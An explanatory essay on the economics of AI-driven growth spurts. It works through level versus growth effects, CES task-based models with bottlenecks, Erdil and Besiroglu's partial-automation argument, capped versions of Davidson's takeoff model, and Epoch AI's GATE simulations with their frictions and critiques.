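# A short growth spurt from AI: whether it could happen and what it would take

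## One-off jumps, lasting growth and the task-based model

A growth spurt is a period of a few years to about two decades in which an economy's output grows far faster than usual and then slows again. Artificial intelligence (AI) might cause one worldwide if it took over a large share of the tasks that people now do for pay. Some economists and AI researchers expect growth to keep speeding up instead. Others expect gains so gradual that no spurt would show in the statistics. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) reports published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

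The usual measure for the world as a whole is gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total output adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without changing the average much, so a forecast of even 10% a year needs a good argument.

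### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output that leaves the later growth rate unchanged, while a growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), called the distinction "fundamental in thinking about policy changes" and gave saving as an example. In the standard growth model, a country that saves more builds more machines and factories and ends up richer. It does not grow faster in the long run, because only technical progress determines the long-run growth of output per person in that model. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line, a level effect moves the economy to a higher, parallel line, and a growth effect makes the line steeper.

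Suppose world output is 100 and would grow at 3% a year without AI. In one future, AI doubles output relative to that trend over five years, and growth then returns to 3%. In another, AI permanently raises the growth rate from 3% to 5%.

| Year | No AI effect (3% a year) | Level effect (doubling over five years, then 3%) | Growth effect (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 116 | 232 | 128 |
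| 10 | 134 | 269 | 163 |
| 20 | 181 | 361 | 265 |
| 40 | 326 | 652 | 704 |

With the level effect, output grows by 18.3% a year for five years, about six times the ordinary rate. From the sixth year it grows at 3% again, but the world stays twice as rich as it would have been. Output under the growth effect takes 36 years to overtake output under the level effect. Someone who had only the growth figures in year three of the level effect could not tell that the boom was about to end.

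A jump in output produces faster annual growth if it takes fewer years. If output rises by a factor G over T years, the average annual growth rate is G^(1/T) − 1. The table applies this formula to jumps of several sizes. Ordinary growth would add to these rates.

| Size of the jump | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 14.9% a year | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Fourfold | 32.0% | 14.9% | 7.2% |
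| Tenfold | 58.5% | 25.9% | 12.2% |

The conversion also runs the other way: growth of 30% a year multiplies output 3.7 times in five years and 13.8 times in ten.

Lucas had much smaller jumps in mind. Removing trade barriers that had cost a country 5% of its output, which Lucas considered an enormous effect, would add only half a percentage point to annual growth if the gain took ten years to arrive. Lucas concluded that level effects cannot raise growth rates by amounts that are "both large and sustained". A spurt from AI would be consistent with this, because growth would be very fast only while the jump lasted. The jump would have to be many times larger than anything a trade reform can produce.

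### What counts as explosive growth

Writers on AI use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times today's rate, but their exact thresholds differ. Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold at more than 30% a year for gross world product, with no minimum duration. That is the upper end of the 20% to 30% that Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used to define "transformative AI".

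Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30% figure but call growth explosive only when annual GWP exceeds 130% of its previous maximum. They do this to exclude recoveries. If a disaster destroyed 30% of world output and the world rebuilt it within a year, growth that year would be 43%, but nobody would be better off than before the disaster. They define output as what statistical agencies would measure, with new kinds of products included, under conditions at least as good as those in rich countries today.

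*The Great Inflection?* is a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two researchers behind the 130% test. In it, Besiroglu proposes a stricter standard that also sets a duration. Growth must be at least ten times the past century's annual average for at least a decade. Clancy applies this to output per person, which grew about 2% a year in the twentieth century. Ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of growth at the twentieth-century rate, which Clancy compares to going from covered wagons to rocket ships in a decade.

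If AI quadrupled output relative to trend over five years, and growth then returned to 3%, output would grow by about 36% a year during the spurt. Each of those years would pass both the 130% test and Davidson's threshold. But the spurt would fail the standard of the debate, because it would last only half the required time. Even averaged over the whole decade, growth would be 18.3% a year, which is less than ten times the old rate. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, given AI that can do most or all human tasks. That estimate is for a decade or more of very fast growth, and Clancy could consistently think a five-year quadrupling much more likely. People therefore disagree about explosive growth partly because they use the term for different events.

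A spurt can also fall short of a threshold even though most people would find it astonishing, so the size of a jump and the number of years it takes are more informative than the label. The doubling over five years in the first table fails all of these tests, although nothing like it has ever happened to the world economy. If background growth is 3% a year and the gain is spread evenly, a doubling has to happen in slightly less than three years for growth to reach 30% a year. A tenfold jump can take almost ten years, and a hundredfold jump almost twenty.

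### Output as a combination of tasks

Economists mostly use a task-based model to estimate how output would change as AI takes over tasks. In this model, the economy's output comes from combining many tasks, each done by people or by machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a literature review, uses a version based on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira and its later extension by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In farming, the tasks might be tilling, planting and harvesting. A task is automated when machines replace people in doing it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the example of threshing grain, which farmers once did by hand. A single combine harvester now replaces dozens of workers.

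In the task-based model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Either can thresh the grain, for example, so the farmer uses whichever costs less. It is much harder to substitute one task for another, so a farmer can't make up for an unplanted field by buying a better harvester.

The result is a bottleneck, or weak link, which is a task whose scarcity limits total output however abundant everything else becomes. Clancy gives the example of an assembly line where machines take over half the stations and do their work instantly. The line moves no faster, because each product still has to pass through the slow stations. But the replaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, and with twice as many people at each of those stations, the work takes half the time. This movement of freed workers and capital is called reallocation, and the assembly line's whole gain comes from it.

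An assembly line is an extreme case, since no amount of one task can replace any amount of another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how far a real economy is from that extreme. At σ = 0 tasks combine in fixed proportions, as on the line. Below 1, every task is essential. Above 1, plenty of one task can stand in for the complete absence of another. The models that matter for bottlenecks set σ below 1, in line with most estimates. The usual formula holds σ constant, which gives it the name CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

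Y = A · [ ∫ xᵢ^ρ di ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, A is overall productivity, and xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The integral sums over all tasks, indexed from 0 to 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. For example, σ = 0.5 gives ρ = −1.

Let s be the share automated, meaning the fraction of tasks, weighted by cost, that AI takes over. The share left to people is f = 1 − s. If machines do an amount M of each automated task and people do an amount H of each of the others, the formula becomes

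Y = A · [ s·M^ρ + f·H^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

A small calculation shows how the bottleneck limits output. If σ = 0.5, AI automates half of the tasks, and A, M and H all start at 1, then output also starts at 1. A tenfold increase in M raises output to 1.82, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 1.998. Output approaches 2 as M grows without limit, because with a negative ρ the term for machines shrinks towards zero while the term for people stays the same. Moving some of the people and capital from the automated tasks to the remaining ones would increase H and raise this limit, but would not remove it.

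Spending also shifts away from the automated tasks. In this example, they account for half of the economy's costs at the start, 9% after the tenfold increase in M, and 0.1% after the thousandfold increase. They become so cheap that almost all spending goes to the tasks that people still do. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied the rising share of spending on sectors with slow productivity growth, such as live entertainment. Trammell and Korinek state the general rule that when inputs are strong complements, the growth rate of output converges to that of the slowest-growing input, whose share of output approaches 100%. Clancy applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that some sectors may meet no obstacle to automation and progress explosively, but unless demand for their products expands enormously, those products will become cheap and the sectors will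 make up little of measured output.

In the formula, AI has a level effect if it takes over a fixed share of tasks and then no more. Output climbs towards the ceiling and stays near it, apart from any growth that comes from other sources. If machines instead take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks every year, indefinitely, Trammell and Korinek show that growth can continue too, provided that people save enough to build the machines. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year yields annual growth of 2%, close to the long-run American rate. If machines can do every task at lower cost than people, f falls to zero, the term for people disappears, and output can grow as fast as the machines multiply.

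### The three views

The participants in the debate mostly accept this framework and disagree about the course that automation will take through it.

On the spurt view, AI quickly takes over most tasks and output jumps by a large factor, but then the tasks left to people limit growth again. This view rests on an argument that Erdil and Besiroglu offer as a fallback in case their stronger arguments fail.

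Davidson considers it plausible but far from certain that growth would keep accelerating. In this scenario, AI does the research as well as the production. New ideas raise output, the extra output funds more AI systems, and those systems find more ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that in a later model by Davidson and colleagues, this runaway growth can happen even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

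Jones and Tonetti use a model to support the view that bottlenecks would spread the gains from AI over decades, and Clancy supports it with a long list of practical obstacles. On this view, the bottlenecks would ease slowly, one at a time, and growth would pick up too gradually to count as a spurt.

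## The view that partial automation would cause a temporary spurt

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a spurt could happen even under assumptions that favor the skeptics. They suppose that people keep some tasks permanently, that nothing can fully replace those tasks, and that AI does not raise the long-run growth rate. Output could still rise so much in so few years that annual growth would temporarily exceed 30%.

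### From nearly free tasks to a hundredfold gain

The derivation starts from the CES formula with ρ below zero. The economy has a fixed stock of inputs, I, that can be divided among the tasks in any way. Erdil and Besiroglu don't specify what the inputs are, but the reader can picture them as workers with their tools.

Before AI, output is highest when workers are divided equally among tasks. If one task had more workers than another, moving some to the task with fewer would raise output, because the scarcer task limits what the others can contribute. With an equal division, output is A · I.

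AI then takes over a share s of the tasks and does them so cheaply that the economy can have as much of them as it likes. Erdil and Besiroglu treat that amount as infinite, so the term for the automated tasks falls to zero and drops out of the formula. All the inputs crowd into the share that is left, f, and each remaining task gets I/f. Output becomes

Y = A · [ f · (I/f)^ρ ]^(1/ρ) = A · I · f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

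Output has grown by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ) from its starting level of A · I. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, AI automates 90% of tasks, so f = 0.1, and ρ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The exponent is then −2, so the economy grows by a factor of 0.1^(−2) = 100, even though people still do a tenth of the tasks and AI has no direct effect on that tenth.

The gain is the product of 1/f and f^(1/ρ), which both equal 10 in the example. The factor 1/f comes from reallocating workers, which puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. The factor f^(1/ρ) comes from the abundance of what the automated tasks produce, and the economy would get it even if nobody changed jobs. In the earlier calculation, which used the same elasticity, AI automated half of the tasks and output could at most double, because the displaced workers stayed where they were. If they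 had all moved to the remaining tasks, output could have quadrupled.

ρ matters more at some values of f than at others. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for ρ from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, who in 2020 put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the US economy at 0.45 to 0.87. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that only values of ρ below about −2 would block a massive gain, and that such values lie outside the plausible range. Substitution between capital and labor is not the same as substitution between tasks, so the estimate supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. But the difference hardly matters in their own example, because even if tasks combined in fixed proportions, as on an assembly line, automating 90% of them would raise output tenfold through reallocation alone.

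At the other end of the range, an elasticity of 0.87, the formula gives a gain of about 50 million times, which isn't credible. That number results from assuming that machine output is infinite.

### The weaknesses that Erdil and Besiroglu concede

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this assumption makes the results too optimistic, especially when ρ and f are close to zero. If AI added at most nine times the human input on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation. The hundredfold example depends less on the assumption than the extreme cases do, but it still needs a great many machines. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises 92-fold if machines supply 1,000 times as much of each automated task as people did, 53-fold if they supply 100 times as much, and only tenfold if they supply ten times as much.

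Computing power sets the limit on such a spurt. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. Raising the supply of 90% of tasks a thousandfold would take about 150 billion such workers for the United States alone. More chips, better chips, and software that needs less computing power per worker would all narrow the gap, but the argument does not cover how fast any of that would happen.

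They also concede that nobody knows what f would be. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest reading it as the share of tasks for which running an AI system as good as a person costs at least as much as employing the person, so it includes more than the tasks that AI is technically unable to do. The argument doesn't imply that this share would be below, say, 25%. Besiroglu said in the debate with Clancy that a share of 25% would still allow a gain of "one or two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. The formula gives 16 times at an elasticity of 0.5.

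Finally, the gain could take too long to arrive. Spread evenly over fifty years, a hundredfold rise adds 9.6% a year and a sixteenfold rise adds 5.7%. Growth at those rates would transform the world economy without coming near 30%. Even over twenty years, a gain of ten to a hundred times adds between 12% and 26% a year, and only the upper part of that range reaches ten times the growth of the past century, the standard that Besiroglu proposed. Besiroglu therefore claims too much in Clancy and Besiroglu by maintaining that explosive growth would follow if automation went from slight to substantial within decades, and that skeptics have to show it would take about a century.

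Erdil and Besiroglu call this argument less robust than their other two. In one of those, AI workers produce new ideas as well as goods, so growth leads to further growth. In the other, AI workers are so cheap to build that the workforce can multiply quickly even without new ideas. The argument from partial automation is meant as a fallback if both fail. But the main reason to expect f to be small is that AI workers would be cheap, which the second argument also assumes. Erdil and Besiroglu recognize this and advise against putting much weight on the fallback if the stronger arguments fail. It applies best if AI workers are cheap and plentiful but something else, such as law or custom, keeps people in some of the jobs.

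*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reviews their paper and Davidson's 2021 report and judges both useful as thought experiments but limited in method. The range of answers supports this criticism. Jones and Tonetti also combine tasks that are essential to one another, yet they estimate a gain of about 4% by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Clancy doubts the argument because a century of automation freed workers for other jobs without speeding up growth.

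### Strong bottlenecks and sudden gains

Partial automation achieves less if it is very hard to substitute one task for another. Besiroglu replies that this would delay explosive growth more than prevent it, and could make it more abrupt. While a few unautomated tasks hold the economy back, the machines' capacity in other tasks mostly goes unused. When AI takes over the last of the unautomated tasks, the economy can use that capacity at once.

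The same formula shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that machines can supply 1,000 times as much of any task they take over as people did, and that they have taken over 90% of tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is already 92 times its old level. Automating the last tenth of tasks raises it to 1,000 times, an 11-fold increase. At an elasticity of about 0.17, where bottlenecks are much tighter, output is only 16 times its old level before the last tenth is automated, and automating it multiplies output by 63.

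Besiroglu also expects investors to target the bottlenecks. If AI did most knowledge work but little physical work, manufacturing and construction would become expensive relative to everything else, and automating them would become more profitable.

The same pattern can occur within a single job or industry. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models tasks with several steps. When machines take over some of the steps, demand for human work on the others rises, but when machines take over all of them, that demand falls and the bottleneck disappears. In economists Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), Fradkin observes that AI could take over every task in one production process long before it could do every task in the economy. A firm could then rebuild the whole process without people and expand it far beyond its old size. On this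 view, a spurt might consist of many separate jumps, one industry at a time. Whether they showed up as a spurt in world output would depend on how close together they happened.

For the economy as a whole, though, Besiroglu's late surge requires AI to remove the last bottleneck. People then have no tasks left to do, so the reason for expecting growth to slow down again no longer applies. The point therefore supports the case for lasting acceleration more than for a temporary spurt.

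### Simulations with a ceiling on automation

The formula compares the economy before and after automation and leaves out the years between. Estimating how fast the economy would grow in those years, and how long that growth would last, requires a model in which automation happens over time. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents one. Its central quantity is the computation used to train the largest AI system so far, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As that quantity grows in the model, AI can do a larger share of tasks, until it can do all of them.

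In this model, AI takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Rational Animations' *When will AI automate all mental work, and how fast?* (2025) gives 2043 as the model's median date for the automation of all mental work. The dates depend on the model's assumptions. For example, *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* found that assuming more research effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel added about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings.

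Davidson's original model always ends in full automation, so it cannot produce a spurt that fades. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports results from a version of the model that has a ceiling on the share of tasks AI can ever do but is otherwise unchanged. The share automated rises with the size of training runs until it reaches the ceiling, and then stays there.

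| Highest share of tasks AI can ever do | Peak annual growth of GWP | Period of growth at 10% a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037, without end |
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 (63 years) |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 (47 years) |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 (34 years) |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 (14 years) |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 (10 years) |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 (5 years) |
| 20% | 6% | none |

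In every row except the first, bottlenecks eventually bring growth back down. Growth stays high while automation is under way because each newly automated task frees people for the remaining tasks, and growing computing power lets machines do more work in the tasks already automated. Once automation reaches its ceiling, no more workers are freed. Machines continue to do more work, but each increase adds less to output than the one before, so growth falls back.

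The spurt is much larger when automation can reach a higher share of tasks, because the later tasks add the most to output. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first tenth of tasks can raise output by at most 23%, while going from 80% to 90% can quadruple it. An economy whose automation stops at 40% therefore misses the largest gains.

The booms in the rows from 40% to 80% are short enough to count as growth spurts. A spurt of 14 years at 10% or more multiplies output at least 3.8 times. With a ceiling of 60%, growth never becomes explosive, though it peaks at more than seven times today's rate. With a ceiling of 90% or higher, the boom lasts more than a generation, and people living through it might reasonably stop thinking of it as temporary.

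The calendar years deserve little weight because they come from a model that Davidson built in 2023, and even in 2023 part of it didn't fit the facts. In the original model, AI needs several orders of magnitude more computation than the systems of that time used before it can do 1% of tasks, although those systems could plainly do more than 1% already. The heights and lengths of the booms also depend on Davidson's assumptions, especially that the share of tasks AI can do rises rapidly from 20% to 100%. A ceiling on automation ends that rise early but doesn't slow it. The simulations therefore answer the worry that some tasks will never be automated, but not Erdil and Besiroglu's worry that the gain might arrive too slowly.

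A second set of simulations partly addresses the question of speed. AI can eventually do everything in these runs, but some tasks form a "long tail" that needs far more computation than the rest, as robotics might. The baseline is also different, with peak growth of 109% and five years between the first double-digit growth and full automation. If a tenth of tasks need a thousand times more computation, growth peaks at 59% and full automation takes six years. If half of them need a billion times more, full automation takes 41 years, but growth still peaks at 37% because automating the easier half quickly is enough to cause a boom. Sometimes growth peaks before full automation. Even then, it stays in double digits throughout, because AI keeps automating tasks in the tail. Growth falls back to normal only if AI can never do some tasks, or can't do them for so long that it makes no difference.

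*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives reasons to expect that some tasks will not be automated, and most of them have little to do with what AI can do. Several state bar associations threatened the startup DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have an AI model feed instructions to a lawyer in a live court case. Fancy buildings still employ doormen, decades after automatic doors became common. Growth depends on the tasks that AI actually does, so such rules and preferences can limit a spurt no matter how capable AI becomes.

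### GATE

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has built a larger model of the same process. *GATE* (2025) describes this Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which traces how investment in chips affects the world's total output and how output in turn affects investment. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked on the model, and its automation rule follows Davidson's, so its results develop the arguments above in more detail but don't independently support them.

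In GATE, a single imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest. The planner can invest in ordinary capital, in AI chips, or in research to improve chips and software. Chips and research both increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software quality. The planner uses some of this compute for training, which determines which tasks AI can do, and the rest to run "digital workers" on those tasks. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person.

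The usual CES formula combines the work of people and digital workers into total labor. Labor, capital and something in fixed supply, such as land, together produce output. The planner invests part of that output in the next round of production.

The share of tasks automated rises with the logarithm of training compute, from the threshold where further automation begins to the threshold where AI can do every task. If these thresholds were 10^26 and 10^36 arithmetic operations, each tenfold increase in compute would automate another tenth of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Epoch AI, following Davidson, calls the distance between the thresholds the "FLOP gap". If the gap is narrow, automation is sudden once it starts.

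*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Both researchers say the size of these effects surprised them. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and even with tighter bottlenecks, growth usually accelerates greatly in the first five years of a simulation. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, lasting for roughly a decade.

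Automating a given share of tasks raises the level of output once, not its growth rate permanently, so these figures don't mean that 30% automation always brings 20% growth. At GATE's default elasticity, automating 30% of tasks and moving all workers to the other 70% can raise the total for labor by a factor of about 2.5 at most. If capital kept pace, that would be enough for five years of growth at 20%. Growth is so fast at that point in the simulation because automation is advancing quickly and machines are multiplying, and it would run out if automation stopped at 30%.

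In GATE, automation continues until AI can do every task. The model therefore supports the spurt view's claim that partial automation can make growth very fast. The capped versions of Davidson's model are more direct evidence for the view's other claim, that growth would then slow down.

### Adding frictions to GATE

Potlogea and Ho regard the default results as too aggressive, and they report what happens with three optional frictions switched on together.

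The "R&D wedge" accounts for the fact that a company keeps only part of the benefit from its own research, since competitors and customers get much of it. The planner in the default version counts all of the benefit, so it spends more on research than companies would. With the wedge set at 10, the planner acts as if research spending were only a tenth as effective as it is. It also sticks to the resulting plan even when the research turns out to be worth more.

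With investor uncertainty, the planner thinks it equally likely that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks and that it will eventually do all of them. The planner invests less at first because returns would be much smaller if AI stopped at 30%. Full automation is always possible in the simulation, so the planner's doubt disappears when AI passes 30%.

Under the third friction, workers can do only the task they started with, and they leave the workforce if AI takes it over. This removes the factor 1/f from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. At 40% automation and with GATE's default elasticity, the largest possible rise in the total for labor drops from 3.7 times to 2.2 times. *GATE* describes this setting as extremely conservative and the default, in which workers change tasks instantly and at no cost, as relatively aggressive. The model has no setting in between, where people would retrain, search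 for work or move house.

With all three frictions in place, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the fastest growth East Asian countries achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

These results show that a large acceleration does not depend on workers changing jobs easily, which matters because Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation relies heavily on reallocation. They are less informative about investors. By the time AI has automated 40% of tasks, the planner already knows that full automation is possible and so has strong reason to spend heavily on reaching it. Real investors would not be certain that full automation was possible.

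### A forecast that its authors reject

With its default settings, GATE predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, more than seven times the International Monetary Fund's forecast for 2026. Potlogea and Ho think this prediction is extremely unlikely to be correct, which is partly why they looked for frictions missing from the model.

The forecast is so high largely because the planner invests so much. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that value. A planner who foresees this will spend enormous sums to make it happen sooner. In the default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. The best-known commitment at the time, the Stargate data center project that OpenAI announced, was $500 billion. The R&D wedge alone barely changes the planner's figure. Adding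 investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15% of world output, still far more than investors have ever put in.

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap. Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, doubt that robots will become cheap, or dislike uncertainty. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main cause, though they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

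This failure affects more than one year's forecast, because growth at any given level of automation in GATE depends on how quickly automation is advancing, which depends on investment. If the model overstates investment by a wide margin, it probably overstates growth at 30% or 40% automation too. The general result, fast growth before full automation, is more reliable than the percentages. Epoch AI itself advises against reading the model's output as precise predictions.

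GATE also leaves out several things that would slow a spurt. It assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, although much work would need robots or other equipment. It has no shortage of training data, no regulation that keeps people in certain occupations, and no new tasks for people to move into. It also leaves out the time firms take to adopt a technology and the power of large firms to hold back supply. On the other hand, technology outside AI never improves in the model, so AI cannot speed up growth by making discoveries in other fields.

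Some critics find the model too aggressive and others find it too conservative, which Potlogea and Ho take as a reason to give its results some weight. But criticism from both sides does not mean that the errors cancel out. The missing robots and slow adoption would matter most in the early years, when a spurt would have to begin, while the missing discoveries might matter more later.

Benzell and Fradkin mainly criticize GATE's formula for combining tasks. It uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as hard to substitute for each other as any other two tasks. Benzell argues that most pairs may be fairly easy to substitute, but that a minority are close complements and would hold the economy back. An average elasticity would then understate the bottlenecks. Benzell recommends that users of the model choose a setting with tighter bottlenecks than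 the average would suggest.

They also tried the model's most cautious settings. GATE lets users raise the computation needed for full automation to as much as 10^41 operations. The default is 10^36, and training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10^25. Even at the maximum, Benzell got 10% growth in 2030. Fradkin changed the FLOP gap, whose true value nobody knows, and this delayed the jump in growth from 2027 to 2028. A model that produces a boom within a few years under every permitted setting cannot be used to estimate how likely a boom is.

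Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand before reading the paper and stayed close to that figure afterward. Both allow that very powerful AI could arrive soon, but they doubt it could raise output that quickly. Benzell imagined that AI able to do any nonphysical task arrived the next day and that a quarter of all work could be done remotely. Machines could not take over the physical work by 2027, because factories and equipment take too long to replace. For the economy to grow 20% in a year, the output of that remote quarter would have to rise by about 80%, and the official statistics would have to include all of the increase.

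## The view that growth would keep accelerating

A one-off gain runs out because nothing renews it. Davidson describes a loop that would renew it, in which output pays for AI researchers and their ideas raise output. Standard growth models already contain most of this loop, but it doesn't close today because a richer economy can't turn its extra output into more people.

### Increasing returns

If a company builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same number of workers and machines, the two factories produce twice as much as one. Doubling the physical inputs therefore at least doubles output, which economists call the replication argument. Unlike a machine, a blueprint can be used in any number of factories at once. An economy that doubles its factories and also improves its blueprints more than doubles its output, which means it has increasing returns to scale.

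Working against this, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu put both forces into two equations:

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A = constant · A^(−φ) · R^λ

As before, Y is output and A is productivity. K is everything that investment can build, including labor once AI can do people's work. β measures how strongly output responds to K when technology stays the same. It equals 1 under the replication argument and is lower if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. R is research effort, which the economy buys with part of its output. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A larger φ means each advance makes the next one harder.

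For productivity to grow at a steady rate, growth in R^λ has to offset growth in A^φ. In the long run, A therefore rises in proportion to R^(λ/φ). If K and R both double, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ + β). When that exponent is above 1, output more than doubles, so the same rate of investment buys more than twice as much capital and research in the next round, and growth speeds up. The condition for accelerating growth is

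λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy, taken from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much harder ideas have become to find. At that value, twice the research effort raises productivity by only about 25%, and doubling productivity takes almost nine times the effort. Growth still accelerates if β is above 0.68. If β is 1, doubling capital and research multiplies output by about 2.5.

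Today's economy falls well short of the condition because investment can build machines but not workers. If labor accounts for 0.7 of production, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume elsewhere in the paper, then β is 0.3 and the sum is 0.62. Even 0.62 is too high, because most research also needs people. In semi-endogenous growth theory, which these equations come from, the long-run growth rate therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and so ultimately on population growth.

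Some historical evidence supports the theory. When food supply limited population, better technology fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. This loop stopped around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. According to the theory, AI labor would restart it, because output could again be turned into more minds. Researchers dispute how far to trust economic data from the distant past, and some economists credit institutions more than population for the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu give these alternatives some weight but still consider the historical argument relatively strong.

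Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. The formula gives infinite output at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the prediction is only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

### Digital workers without new ideas

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument leaves research out altogether. Technology never improves, and output comes from workers and capital in the usual way, but investment can now build the workers. Such an economy grows as fast as it can copy itself. How fast that is depends on the saving rate, meaning the share of output that people invest, and on the cost of the chips and electricity needed to match one average American worker. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

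cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The cost of a digital worker depends mainly on how much computation it takes to replace a person, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimate using the human brain as a guide. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess in 2020 was that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 prices, a digital worker would then cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20%, which Western countries have reached in the past, would be enough for explosive growth.

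At a higher estimate for the brain of 10^16 operations per second, which Carlsmith also considered possible, a digital worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. With a saving rate of 20%, it would grow by about 6% a year. But the price of computation was halving roughly every two and a half years, so waiting a decade would cut the cost sixteenfold, more than offsetting the higher estimate. AI systems might also need less computation than a brain does, or more.

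The calculation treats wear on the chips as negligible, although the cost estimate assumes they last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if 30% of the stock wore out each year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. They also leave out robots. An industrial welding robot cost about $100,000 in 2015. If every digital worker needed one, the formula would give growth of about 7% at a saving rate of 20%. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but physical work could easily be the larger part of the cost.

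Another objection is that copying an economy makes it bigger without making anyone richer. Twice as many people with twice as many machines produce twice as much, so each person has the same amount as before. AI workers would not consume the goods they made, so people would have to find uses for many times more of the same kinds of goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this makes explosive growth considerably harder if AI can't speed up research, but they reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

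Growth on this second route is fast but steady. It accelerates only if digital workers keep getting cheaper, which requires research into better chips or software. Even so, this route may be more dependable than the first. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth across the models they review, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

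### A network of research sectors

The equations above treat research as a single activity, but AI is automating it unevenly, with software first. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, divides research into sectors that form a network. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better AI software can help design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

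They identify two loops in this network. The technological loop runs from one research sector to another. In the economic loop, new technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. "Explosive" here means that the growth rate keeps rising, which is a different test from growth of 30% a year.

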